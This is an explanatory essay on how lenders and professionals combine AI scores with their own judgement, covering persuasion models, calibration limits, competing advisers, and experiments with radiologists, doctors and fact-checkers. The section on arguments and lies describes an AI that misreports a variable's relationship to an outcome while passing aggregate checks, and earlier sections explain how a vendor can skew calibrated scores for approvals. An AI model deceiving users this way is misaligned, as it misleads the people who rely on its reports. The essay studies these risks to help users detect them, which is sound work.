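A lender that takes scores at face value can lose much more, even if it requires them to pass a calibration test. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study a designer who must keep calibration error, the average gap between the score and the actual frequency of the outcome, within a set limit. The recipient trusts the score and chooses the best action for that probability.

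In the loan example, each percentage point of average error allowed in the scores, up to ten, gives the vendor two more approvals and the lender two fewer correct decisions. With no error allowed, the vendor gets 80 approvals. With five points allowed, it can show a score of 50% for 90 applicants, of whom 44% repay, and 0% for the other ten. The lender approves the 90 and makes 50 correct decisions, ten fewer than if it denied everyone. With ten points allowed, the vendor can show 50% for all 100 applicants, and the lender makes 40 correct decisions.

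Feng and Tang prove that whenever a designer's payoff depends only on the score shown, the best scores for the designer are too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom and exactly calibrated in the middle, although some of these parts may be empty. In the example, the vendor exaggerates only the scores that lead to approval. Feng and Tang also give an efficient method for calculating the best scores, so a vendor with enough data wouldn't need trial and error.

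The pattern doesn't prove that anyone intended to mislead. Feng and Tang note that researchers have found similar errors at both extremes in ordinary neural networks, and suggest that a network's training objective may have the same effect as a designer's interests. The lender should correct the score before acting on it, whatever the cause.

To find the error, the lender would need the outcomes of about 600 loans with a score of 50%, which would give it a good chance of distinguishing a repayment rate of 44% from one of 50%. An overall test result is not enough, because it averages errors at the threshold with errors that do no harm. The lender should look separately at the scores just above its own threshold, where a vendor paid for approvals has the most to gain.

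### A vendor that learns how sceptical you are

Some lenders discount whatever an AI tells them. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model a receiver who moves only part of the way from her prior $\mu$ to the probability that Bayes' rule gives. If she moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way and her threshold is $t$, the designer has to make its message stronger, so that the true probability after it is at least

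$$\mu + \frac{t - \mu}{\alpha}$$

With a prior of 40% and a threshold of 50%, a lender that moves its estimate only halfway from the prior to the true chance of repayment will approve only if that chance is at least 60%. The vendor can then recommend only 27 bad applicants, and the lender makes 73 correct decisions instead of 60. A lender that moves a quarter of the way requires a chance of at least 80% and makes 90 correct decisions. If it moved less than a sixth of the way, no recommendation could persuade it.

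Too much scepticism thus helps against a vendor that designs its signal around that scepticism, but it leads to mistakes when the scores are honest. The lender that moves only halfway towards the score would treat an honest 55% as 47.5% and refuse a loan it should make.

The advantage also depends on the vendor's response. In Pan and colleagues' model, the designer has to learn $\alpha$ from the receiver's decisions over many rounds. The best method starts with very convincing recommendations and weakens them in small steps until the receiver refuses. This works because the vendor loses only a few approvals when a recommendation is stronger than necessary, but loses all of them when it is too weak. The loss from not knowing $\alpha$ grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds, so squaring the number of loan applications adds only a fixed amount to it. A large lender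 whose officers react predictably should therefore expect the vendor to find out how much evidence they need.

### Asking a second AI

An officer who distrusts the vendor can ask another AI, but this can make the first source's advice a less accurate statement of what it believes. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what the user's personal AI will say but doesn't know whether she will consult it. The adviser chooses a figure to bring her final decision as close as possible to a target.

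Suppose the adviser wants the officer to settle on a loan of $70,000. Her own first guess is also $70,000, her chatbot would suggest $60,000, and she averages all the figures she has. If the adviser is certain that she will ask the chatbot, he tells her $80,000, which brings the average to $70,000. If there is a 50% chance that she will ask it, his best figure is about $73,000. She then settles on about $71,500 if she doesn't ask and about $67,700 if she does.

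In this model, an adviser who wants the person he advises to reach the truth has the same incentive to exaggerate as one who wants to mislead her. He exaggerates more the more likely she is to consult the other AI. He exaggerates most when her trust in that AI is moderate, because if she trusted it completely, his own figure would have no influence. The model assumes that she takes each figure at face value and doesn't try to work out what the adviser is doing.

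Liu and Sinchaisri also tested a simple form of counteraction on 69 participants, who made forecasts such as the number of applications for a city grant. The advice was scripted but labelled as coming from AI systems. When participants saw two AI figures, they gave 37% of the weight to their organisation's AI, 28% to the personal AI and 35% to their own first guess. The researchers then set the organisation's figure so that its error exactly cancelled the personal AI's. The average error of the final forecasts was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, but the uncertainty was wide enough that the adjustment may have made no difference. It did not cancel the errors in participants' own first guesses, which still counted towards their final forecasts.

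When participants in the experiment had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see a second opinion from the personal AI, they got it in 51% of rounds. With ten-character codes they got it in 25%, partly because many who tried ran out of time. A vendor that wants to be the only source of advice may not have to hide the alternatives if it can make them slightly inconvenient.

### When competing advisers reveal the truth

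Several biased advisers can be as good as one honest adviser if their biases offset each other. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of medical AIs that each favour their sponsor's drugs but, other things being equal, prefer a better treatment. If every relevant company has such an AI, the preferences for particular drugs cancel out, and the AIs' average preference matches the doctor's.

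The central condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs matches the user's payoff, apart from a constant. Suppose a lender who wants correct loan decisions consults two vendors. Both value a correct decision at 1 point, but vendor A also gets 2 points for every approval and vendor B gets 2 for every refusal. Their average payoff is 1 point per correct decision plus a constant, so it matches the lender's payoff apart from that constant.

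Suppose the lender is in the position described earlier, with 80 approvals and 60 correct decisions. If either vendor revealed everything, the lender would make 100 correct decisions, with 40 approvals and 60 refusals. Vendor A keeps quiet because its score would fall from 220 points to 180, while vendor B tells the lender the truth because its score would rise from 100 to 220.

The general proof works the same way. Full disclosure has the same effect on the user's decisions whichever adviser makes it. If disclosure would make the user better off, it would also raise the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, so at least one adviser would gain by disclosing. The situation is therefore stable only if the user already does as well as she would with an adviser who shared her interests. If the average matches her payoff only to within $\varepsilon$, she loses at most $2\varepsilon$.

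The conditions are demanding. The advisers must all have the same information, the lender must know what rule each of them follows, and a single honest adviser must be able to tell it the best action. The result also covers only changes that one adviser makes alone, so it doesn't protect the lender if vendors A and B agree to keep quiet and share the proceeds. Five vendors that all earn a fee per approval are no better than one, because no average of their payoffs depends on whether the applicant repays.

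Collina and colleagues relax some of these conditions. In one version of the model, the user tests each adviser and then signs up with the best one. Competition to be chosen then protects her even if an honest adviser could not show her the exact best action.

They also checked whether suitable averages exist. They took an AI with one set of instructions as the "human", created 100 variants by rewording the instructions, and compared their judgements on 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average was much closer to the "human" than the best single variant. They found similar results for film ratings and opinion survey answers. These results make the condition more plausible when advisers differ by chance. They are weaker evidence about vendors that share a commercial interest, because averaging doesn't remove a common bias.

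### Arguments and lies

All these models are about information. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and limits the Bayesian kind to people who understand how the information arises and respond to it rationally. An AI can also influence an officer by rhetoric, such as a fluent paragraph on why an applicant deserves a chance. The paragraph contains information if it mentions that the applicant won a lawsuit, but a rational officer would ignore warm words that the software attaches equally to every applicant.

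A rational receiver who knows how the signal was designed can't be worse off on average than she would be without it. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be the reason. If officers make worse decisions with the software than without it, they have either misunderstood the design or responded to the wording. The lender can tell which happened by showing the same recommendations to two randomly chosen groups of officers and including the accompanying text for only one group.

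Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the designer can choose what to find out but must report it truthfully. An AI that lies about its findings breaks that assumption, and checking its claims against known facts may not expose the lie. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a population in which 40% of people need treatment. The system's designer gives the AI a new variable that splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI can report a false relationship that is still consistent with 40% of people needing treatment.

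In the loan setting, an AI might claim that the smaller group contains exactly the 40 applicants who would repay. If all 40 are actually in the larger group, a lender that believed the claim would approve 40 bad applicants and make only 20 correct decisions. The overall repayment rate is 40% in both cases, so the lender needs outcomes for each group to tell them apart.

When a developer reports that a model has deceived people in tests, a user should stop assuming its scores are sincere and estimate how likely an insincere one is. Suppose 90% of applicants repay when an "approve" is sincere, and 40% when it is insincere and therefore uninformative. If the recommendation is sincere with probability $h$, the chance of repayment is $0.4 + 0.5h$. A lender who requires a 50% chance of repayment can follow it if $h$ is at least 20%, but one who requires 80% needs $h$ to be at least 80%. If the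 AI chose its lies to do harm, so that nobody with an insincere "approve" repaid, these lenders would need $h$ to be at least 56% and 89%, respectively.

Tests can only suggest a value for $h$, because a model that passes them may still give false scores on real loans, and one that deceives on one kind of task may still give some honest scores. *Friend or Foe* describes a trade-off for a user who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned with her. She has to decide how much information and discretion to give it, and more of either lets the AI help her more if it is honest but mislead her more if it isn't.

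### What a lender can ask for

The lender should first ask for the AI's full score from before the vendor turned it into a recommendation. In the loan example, this would raise the number of correct decisions from 60 to 100. A number on the screen isn't enough, because the vendor may already have grouped good and bad applicants under a single score of 50%.

For that reason the lender also needs the rule that converts the AI's output into what appears on the screen, including any cut-offs, and notice of every change to it. If the vendor refuses because the rule is a trade secret, the lender can learn part of it by submitting test applications that differ in one detail. It can at least see where "deny" changes to "approve", and whether that point is related to its own threshold.

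The lender can use the vendor's payment terms to predict which way the signal will be biased, and may also be able to change those terms. If the vendor earns $50 for each approved loan but must pay $100 when a borrower defaults, it gains $50 on a good loan and loses $50 on a bad one. It then wants the lender to approve exactly the applicants who will repay, so its best strategy is to reveal which ones they are.

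Outcome records can reveal a design that the vendor won't explain. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the recommendation the designer dislikes is always right, and the one the designer likes is only just good enough to follow. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least a 50% chance of repaying. It should be suspicious if barely half of the applicants marked "approve" repay, since an honest recommendation would normally include many applicants well above that threshold. The AI may instead be poor at telling applicants apart, but then its recommendation is of little use anyway. The lender sees repayment only from applicants it approves (the selective labels problem), so it should also ask for records from the vendor's other customers and approve a few "deny" cases at random.

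A second source is most useful if it is paid differently from the first, such as a credit bureau that charges the same fee whatever the lender decides. The lender should regularly consult it on a sample of applications that the first vendor can't predict, and should make the second opinion appear automatically on the officer's screen.

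## How biases make people rely on the AI too little or too much

A lender can lose most of the benefit of an AI's scores if its loan officers give them the wrong weight, even when the AI is honest and the lender corrects the scores and shows them in full. Economists measure this loss against the Bayesian benchmark, the result of combining all the evidence by Bayes' rule and acting on it optimally.

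### The weight on the AI's evidence

In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a simple way to describe people who depart from Bayes' rule. His formula keeps the rule but lets a person count each piece of evidence for more or less than it is worth. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to someone who has an own reading and then sees an AI's output:

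$$\log \text{odds}(\text{final}) = b \cdot \log \text{LR}(\text{AI}) + d \cdot \log \text{odds}(\text{own reading})$$

LR(AI) is the likelihood ratio of the AI's output, calculated from cases in which the person's own reading is the same. A Bayesian has $b = d = 1$. In automation neglect, $b$ is smaller than $d$, so the person gives the AI's evidence too little weight compared with her own. In automation bias, $b$ is larger than $d$.

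Suppose an officer gives an applicant a 40% chance of repaying. Among applicants with that reading, the AI's output is three times as common for repayers as for non-repayers, so her odds should rise from 2:3 to 2:1, or 67%. With $d = 1$, she reaches only 54% if $b = 0.5$, but 86% if $b = 2$. If her threshold for approving a loan is 60%, the neglect ($b = 0.5$) makes her refuse a loan she should approve. If the threshold is 75%, the bias ($b = 2$) makes her approve a loan she should refuse.

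Neglect of this kind wastes information, but it can't make her decisions worse than without the AI. Her final estimate always lies between her own reading and the correct probability, so any change the AI causes in her decision is an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for $d = 1$. They also prove that it fails for automation bias, because a person who overreacts can overshoot the correct probability and cross the threshold by mistake.

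### Counting the same facts twice

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating the AI's judgment and one's own as independent evidence, even if both are based on the same file. A person makes this mistake when she uses the AI's overall likelihood ratio instead of its ratio among cases that she reads the same way as the current one.

Suppose half of all applicants repay. An officer reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 30%. The AI, which has used everything she saw along with other records, puts it at 60%. The right answer is 60%, since the AI's estimate already reflects what she saw. But she multiplies the AI's odds of 3:2 by her own odds of 3:7, which gives 9:14, or 39%. Her threshold for approval is 50%, so she denies the loan. If the lender gains $100 when a loan is repaid and loses $100 when it isn't, each such denial costs the lender $20 on average.

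Her mistake also makes her look as if she distrusts the AI. To get from 30% to 60%, she should have given the AI's output a likelihood ratio of 3.5, but she used 1.5. Someone who fitted Grether's formula to this decision, with the correct likelihood ratio and $d = 1$, would find a $b$ of about 0.32 and diagnose severe automation neglect. Yet she took the AI's score at face value. She needs to know that the AI has already read the file, so telling her to trust it more would teach her the wrong lesson.

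Correlation neglect makes people overconfident when the two sources agree. If her reading and the score are both 80%, the right answer is still 80%, but multiplying the odds gives 94%. A lender with a threshold of 90% would then make a loan it should refuse.

### Can too much trust hurt someone with nothing to add?

Dreyfuss and Hoong state that there is "no scope for automation bias" when a person has no residual information. This is true if automation bias means giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own reading. Without residual information, the best weight on that reading is zero, so nobody can give it too little.

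It isn't true of everything the formula covers. Grether's weight applies to the AI's *evidence*, which still has to be combined with the prior, and a person can exaggerate that evidence while ignoring her own reading completely. Suppose the prior odds of repayment are 2 to 1, about the same as in Dreyfuss and Hoong's pool, and the true odds for an applicant are $o$. The AI's evidence then has a likelihood ratio of $o/2$. An officer who gives it double weight arrives at

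$$2 \times \left(\frac{o}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{o^2}{2}$$

With a threshold of 50%, she approves only if this is at least 1, so $o$ must be at least $\sqrt{2}$, which corresponds to a probability of 59%. She therefore wrongly denies every applicant whose true chance of repaying is between 50% and 59%. If the true chance is 55%, for example, she thinks it is 43%.

Doubling the weight pushes each estimate further from the base rate, so the officer misjudges applicants whose true probability is between the base rate and the threshold. With an even prior and a threshold of 75%, the same officer would wrongly approve applicants between 63% and 75%. If the threshold equals the base rate, exaggeration doesn't affect yes-or-no decisions. Too little weight causes the opposite mistakes. With prior odds of 2 to 1 and a threshold of 50%, an officer who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight approves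 everyone above 33%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists could avoid this problem because the score on their screens already included the prior, so anyone who adopted it would have been right. The danger is greater when an AI reports only "evidence of risk: high", or when most people in the pool repay and an officer reads a score of 55% as a warning, then reacts to the warning instead of the number.

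### When more help makes things worse

How much harm double-counting does depends on how much the person and the AI have in common. Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI assistance into two parts:

$$\text{benefit of assistance} = \text{value of the AI's added information} - \text{behavioural penalty}$$

The first part is the marginal value of the AI's output, and the second is what a real person loses by combining that output badly with her own evidence. If that loss is larger than the marginal value, she does better without the AI.

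They work this out for a person who estimates a quantity, such as an applicant's future income, and suffers from correlation neglect. Imagine that the officer has ten facts of equal quality, and that the average income of all applicants is worth as much to her as another ten. The AI has its own set of facts and shows her its estimate, but not the facts behind it. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's facts that she already has. Their formulas give the following results, where "best" means the smallest average squared error:

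| Overlap | Officer alone is best if the AI has | Officer with the AI is best if it has | AI alone is best if it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never | up to 17 facts | over 17 facts |
| 60% | under 4 facts | 4 to 12 facts | over 12 facts |
| 80% | under 10 facts | never | over 10 facts |

When the overlap is below 50%, the officer always does better with the AI's estimate than without it, because most of the information in it is new to the officer. Above 50%, a weak AI's estimate makes the officer do worse. Above a second limit, which is 75% in this example and higher for a more expert officer, giving the officer the AI's estimate is never the best choice.

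The case of ten facts and 80% overlap illustrates both parts. On a scale where someone with no facts has a squared error of 1, the officer alone has an error of 0.50. The AI's two new facts could reduce that to 0.47 if she used its estimate properly. But she counts the eight shared facts twice, which adds 0.04 and leaves her at 0.51.

Overlap in this sense is easily confused with the absence of residual information, which depends on the share of the *officer's* facts that the AI has. Suppose the AI has 40 facts, including all ten of hers. She has no residual information, but the overlap is only 25%, so seeing the AI's estimate cuts her error from 0.50 to 0.22. She would do better still by adopting its estimate, which has an error of 0.20. If the AI instead has only five facts, all of them hers, the overlap is 100%, but she has five facts that it lacks. She should then ignore the AI, because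 averaging in its estimate raises her error to 0.56.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap will stay about the same as AI models improve, as long as new models draw more facts from the same pool. A stronger AI then moves a lender to the right in the table, and they conclude that the AI alone will eventually do best in every field if people don't learn to use it better. But their model is not based on data, and its officer makes only one mistake. She takes the AI's estimate at full value, while real people may also discount it.

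### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues tested for both mistakes. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist worked in several conditions, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and was never given the histories. The radiologists knew this and had studied fifty examples of its output beforehand.

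Most of the radiologists read each patient in only one condition. To measure how people update, the researchers had 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its probabilities and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them, because the radiologists had information that the AI's probabilities didn't reflect, some of it from the clinical histories. Among cases with the same AI probability, the radiologists' readings still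 predicted the specialists' opinion.

The AI did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's when they could see the AI's probabilities. The clinical history, by contrast, brought their answers 4% closer to the experts'.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who had been confident, usually correctly, that the condition was absent. The proof above shows that neglect alone can't explain the harm.

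Correlation neglect can make people adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate, it is evidence of disease when taken alone. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own will therefore raise hers to about 72%. But both estimates are based on the same image. If sick patients who look like this to her usually get an AI probability well above 30%, she should lower her estimate.

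This error appeared in the data. In cases where double-counting should move the radiologists' probabilities away from the experts' verdict, the average gap between the two grew by 0.042 when the radiologists saw the AI's output. In cases where the theory predicted an improvement, the gap shrank by 0.095. The average gap over the whole experiment was 0.22.

In the version of Grether's formula that fitted best, the radiologists ignored the overlap and gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own. Assuming that they allowed for the overlap doubled the estimated weight on the AI to 0.53 but made the fit much worse. With the best-fitting weights, the loan officer from the earlier example, who had a reading of 30% and a score of 60%, would reach 35% instead of 39%, and both errors pull her towards her own view.

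Open distrust probably doesn't explain the low weight, since only 16% of the participants thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference either. Individual results also varied a lot, with 48% of the radiologists doing better with the AI and the rest no better or worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI and sometimes discount correct findings.

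CheXpert dates from 2019, and current systems may well be more accurate. A radiologist would have more to gain from a better AI, but she would lose much of that gain if she kept the same habits.

### Other experiments and medical trials

The radiologists' results fit a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average difference as −0.23 standard deviations, which is modest, but says the combination did worse than *either* alone. That is a much stronger claim, because a person using AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than she would without it, like the officer whose error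 fell from 0.50 to 0.22.

Combinations of people and AI did better on tasks that involve creating content and on tasks in which people outperform the AI on their own, according to MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers work. Amin and colleagues' model would predict the second finding, because double-counting does little harm when the person's own evidence deserves most of the weight. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the AI systems in them are now several generations old. If combinations tend to do worse where the AI is stronger, the problem should become more common as AI improves, unless people also get better at using it.

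Trials with doctors and chatbots since then have given mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on diagnosing patients from written cases. Those who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it had access to much better answers than the ones they gave.

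Two trials from 2025 were more encouraging. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about how to manage a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI diagnose each case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to show that it was better than the assisted clinicians.

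Assisted doctors did not clearly beat the AI in either of these trials. This is less surprising given that all three trials used written cases, which gave the AI every fact the doctor had. A doctor could add only better reasoning or general knowledge, whereas on a ward she could also examine the patient. The trials are good evidence of how much doctors lose by departing from a strong AI that has the same information, but they don't measure what doctors contribute when they know more than the AI.

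### Reading less carefully because the AI has already read it

So far, the officer's own reading has been fixed, and she has made mistakes only in combining it with the score. An AI can also change how much work she does on the file, in theory even if she has no bias. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and the lender gains $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $100 on each that is not. Beth, whose signs are right 75% of the time, gets a tenth of whatever the lender earns. Reading an application takes effort she would pay $2 to avoid.

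Without an AI, her reading earns the lender $25 per application. Her share is $2.50, so she reads. Then the lender buys an AI that gives half the applicants a score of 60% and the other half 40%. Following the scores without reading would earn $10 per application. Reading would still bring the total to $25, but it would now add only $15, of which her share is $1.50, so she stops reading. The lender's decisions fall from 75% right to 60% right, even though the AI is honest and calibrated and the lender follows its scores exactly.

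*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses this problem from the employer's side. An employer that needs its staff to keep making an effort may prefer to invest less in the AI's reliability, or to let the person decide even when the AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants. In the example, the lender could also raise Beth's share to a fifth, which would make reading worth $3 to her.

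Dell'Acqua found the effect among recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He had 181 professionals assess 44 résumés each with help from an AI whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendations automatically. People may also save their effort for the hard cases. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that participants worked less when the AI was confident, even though they were overconfident in their own judgement and so gave its predictions too little weight.

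Working less on such cases is sensible if nothing in the file could bring the score below the threshold. It becomes a problem when the AI is confident and wrong in ways that only a careful reader would notice, as with a forged payslip. Not every profession responds in the same way. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues took 4% longer per patient when they had the AI's probabilities.

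### Finding the biases in decision records

A lender can look for these errors in the records it would collect to test for residual information, if it also stores each officer's final probability. For each officer, it fits two regressions on the same cases, using the AI score and the reading she gave before seeing it. One predicts repayment, which gives the weights she should use, and the other predicts her final estimate, which gives the weights she does use. The first regression would put no weight on Anna's reading, so any weight she gives it is a mistake, but the same weight might be too small for Beth.

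Dreyfuss and Hoong plotted each decision with the specialist's own reading on the horizontal axis and the AI score on the vertical axis, then drew the line between approvals and denials. When specialists have no residual information, the line should be flat, at the score where approval becomes worthwhile. The actual line sloped steeply, because specialists who liked an applicant approved at low scores and those who didn't refused at high ones. The slope shows that specialists gave their own readings too much weight, but either automation neglect or correlation neglect could have produced it.

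Comparing particular groups of cases helps to tell the two apart. In every row of the table except the last, the prior is even and the officer sees a score of 80% and has no residual information. The last row describes officers in general.

| Error | What her records would show |
|---|---|
| Automation neglect | Final estimate stays near 80% if her reading was also 80%, but falls well short of 80% if her reading was 50% |
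| Correlation neglect | Final estimate rises to about 94% if her reading was also 80%, but is right if her reading was 50% |
| Exaggerating the AI's evidence | Final estimate rises to about 94% even if her reading was 50% |
| Reduced effort | Her readings predict repayment less well, and take less time, on days when she expects to see a score |

An officer can show automation bias against her own reading only if she knows something the AI does not. If Beth had this bias, she would refuse nearly everyone with a score of 30%, including the applicants with a good sign, 56% of whom would repay. The lender could discover this mistake only by approving some of these applicants at random.

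Records that contain only "approve" and "deny" are much harder to interpret. An officer who uses a threshold of 75% when the lender's is 50% will override many favourable scores, which looks like neglect of the AI. But nearly all her overrides will be refusals, whereas an officer who neglects the AI will usually override it in both directions. Dreyfuss and Hoong could rule out a different threshold for most of their specialists, who approved when their own estimate was above 50% and denied when it was below. An officer who follows recommendations to avoid blame, as Albright's bail judges may have done, would seem to have automation bias, but her written estimates would still differ from the AI's.

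## Deciding whether the AI should decide alone

An employer whose records show that officers misuse the AI's scores can retrain the officers or let the AI make some decisions alone. The second option makes sense only for cases that the AI would decide better by itself. An officer who makes decisions worse on one kind of application may still improve them on another, so the employer has to compare her with the AI at each score.

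### Comparing people with the AI at each score

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, propose a simple test. Let $x$ be a calibrated AI score, and let $V(x)$ be the share of cases with that score that people decide correctly when they can see it. An AI that decides alone picks the more likely outcome, so it is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The employer should automate the cases for which

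$$V(x) < \max\{x,\, 1-x\}$$

and leave the rest to people.

A perfect reasoner with no residual information ties with the AI on this test, because she makes the same decision at every score. Anyone else without residual information can only tie or do worse. Anna, for example, turns down one in five applicants with a score of 90%, so she is right about only 74% of them.

Beth's signs add information, but suppose she trusts them so much that she always follows them. She is then right 75% of the time at every score, while the AI is right 90% of the time at a score of 90% but only 70% of the time at a score of 30%. If the lender automates the high-scoring applications and leaves the low-scoring ones to Beth, it makes 84 correct decisions out of 100, the most anyone could make using both the AI's score and Beth's signs. The lender gets the full benefit of her evidence without having to teach her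 how much weight to give it.

A lender can also run the test by looking only at overrides, because a person's results differ from the AI's only in the cases where she overrides it. If she overrides a share $o$ of the cases with a given score, and a share $g$ of those overrides are right, then

$$V(x) = \max\{x,\, 1-x\} + o\,(2g - 1)$$

With equal stakes, Beth beats the AI at that score if more than half of her overrides are right. She is right in 9 of the 16 cases where she approves a low-scoring applicant, but in only about a quarter of the 18 cases where she refuses a high-scoring one. A lender with unequal stakes would add up what the overrides earned or lost. Because of the selective labels problem, the lender can judge an officer's refusals only if it approves some of those applicants at random.

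### Five ways to divide the work

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested their method on fact-checking. They used a database of statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia and labelled. About 65% of the statements were true. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers then recalibrated these estimates. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

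In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's score. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone, at 73.3%. But when the score was 50%, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI.

The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five policies, which they tested in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants. Each participant worked through 40 statements, eight under each policy, though the AI decided some statements without them.

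| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI below 33% and above 69%, people in between | The AI score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI below about 40% and above 68%, people in between | Only the share of true statements among those left to them | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The AI score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three averaged scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
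| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The largest error was 1.6 percentage points, for people who decided without the AI. When the researchers predicted that figure again from the second group's own results, they missed by 2.0 points. These errors are small compared with the six-point gap between the best and worst policies, but they are too large for the predictions to rank policies that are close together.

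The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points, so it was worth keeping people involved. Showing them the AI score on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from giving each statement to people or the AI, whichever was better at it, rather than from having both work on the same one.

People used the AI's scores too little mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting any neglect of the AI's evidence would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment did the opposite, giving their own evidence close to the right weight and the AI's far too little. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own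 abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that all participants combine evidence in the same way, so an employer should check which mistake its own staff make.

### The same people with a stronger AI

The August 2026 version also estimates what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The researchers kept their 2024 measurements of people's accuracy at each score and substituted the new model's scores on 5,000 statements.

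| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division between people and AI | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Letting people decide everything was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but would be 3.4 points worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy with that model would still leave about one statement in seven to people, but they would barely improve on the AI, because most of those statements have scores near the edge of the range where people do better.

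The new model may be even more accurate than these figures suggest. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

### What overlapping information does to the prediction

The predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI shows them. This holds if a person reasons correctly and her evidence, like Beth's, is independent of the AI's given the outcome. It can fail badly if the person and the AI rely on the same facts.

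Suppose an officer and an AI read the same file and always reach the same view. If the screen shows 50% because the file is ambiguous, the officer can't tell whether the applicant will repay, and she is right half the time. But the screen could also show 50% because the software has merged applicants who will certainly repay with an equal number who will certainly default. The officer can then tell them apart from the file and is right every time. The same $V(50\%)$ would therefore have to be 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

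In the fact-checking experiment, people's judgments overlapped little with the AI's. The correlation between their probabilities and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Even so, the statements on which the AI was confident seem to have been slightly easier for people too, which probably explains why people without the AI did better than predicted. The overlap is likely to be much greater for loan officers who read the same application as the AI.

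A lender with such officers can still compare $V(x)$ with the AI's accuracy, because the comparison needs only the results of officers who saw the full score. The lender should be more careful about using those results to predict outcomes with less detailed scores or with another AI. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol has this weakness. Like the participants, the model could search the web, so their searches may add less to its scores than they added to GPT-4o's. If so, even 13.9% of the statements would be too many to leave to people.

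### When the person wants something else

A person can also do worse than the AI because she has different aims. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* models an employer who sees the AI's prediction and either acts on it or passes the case to an agent with private evidence. The agent combines all the evidence perfectly, but she may require stronger or weaker evidence than the employer would before acting.

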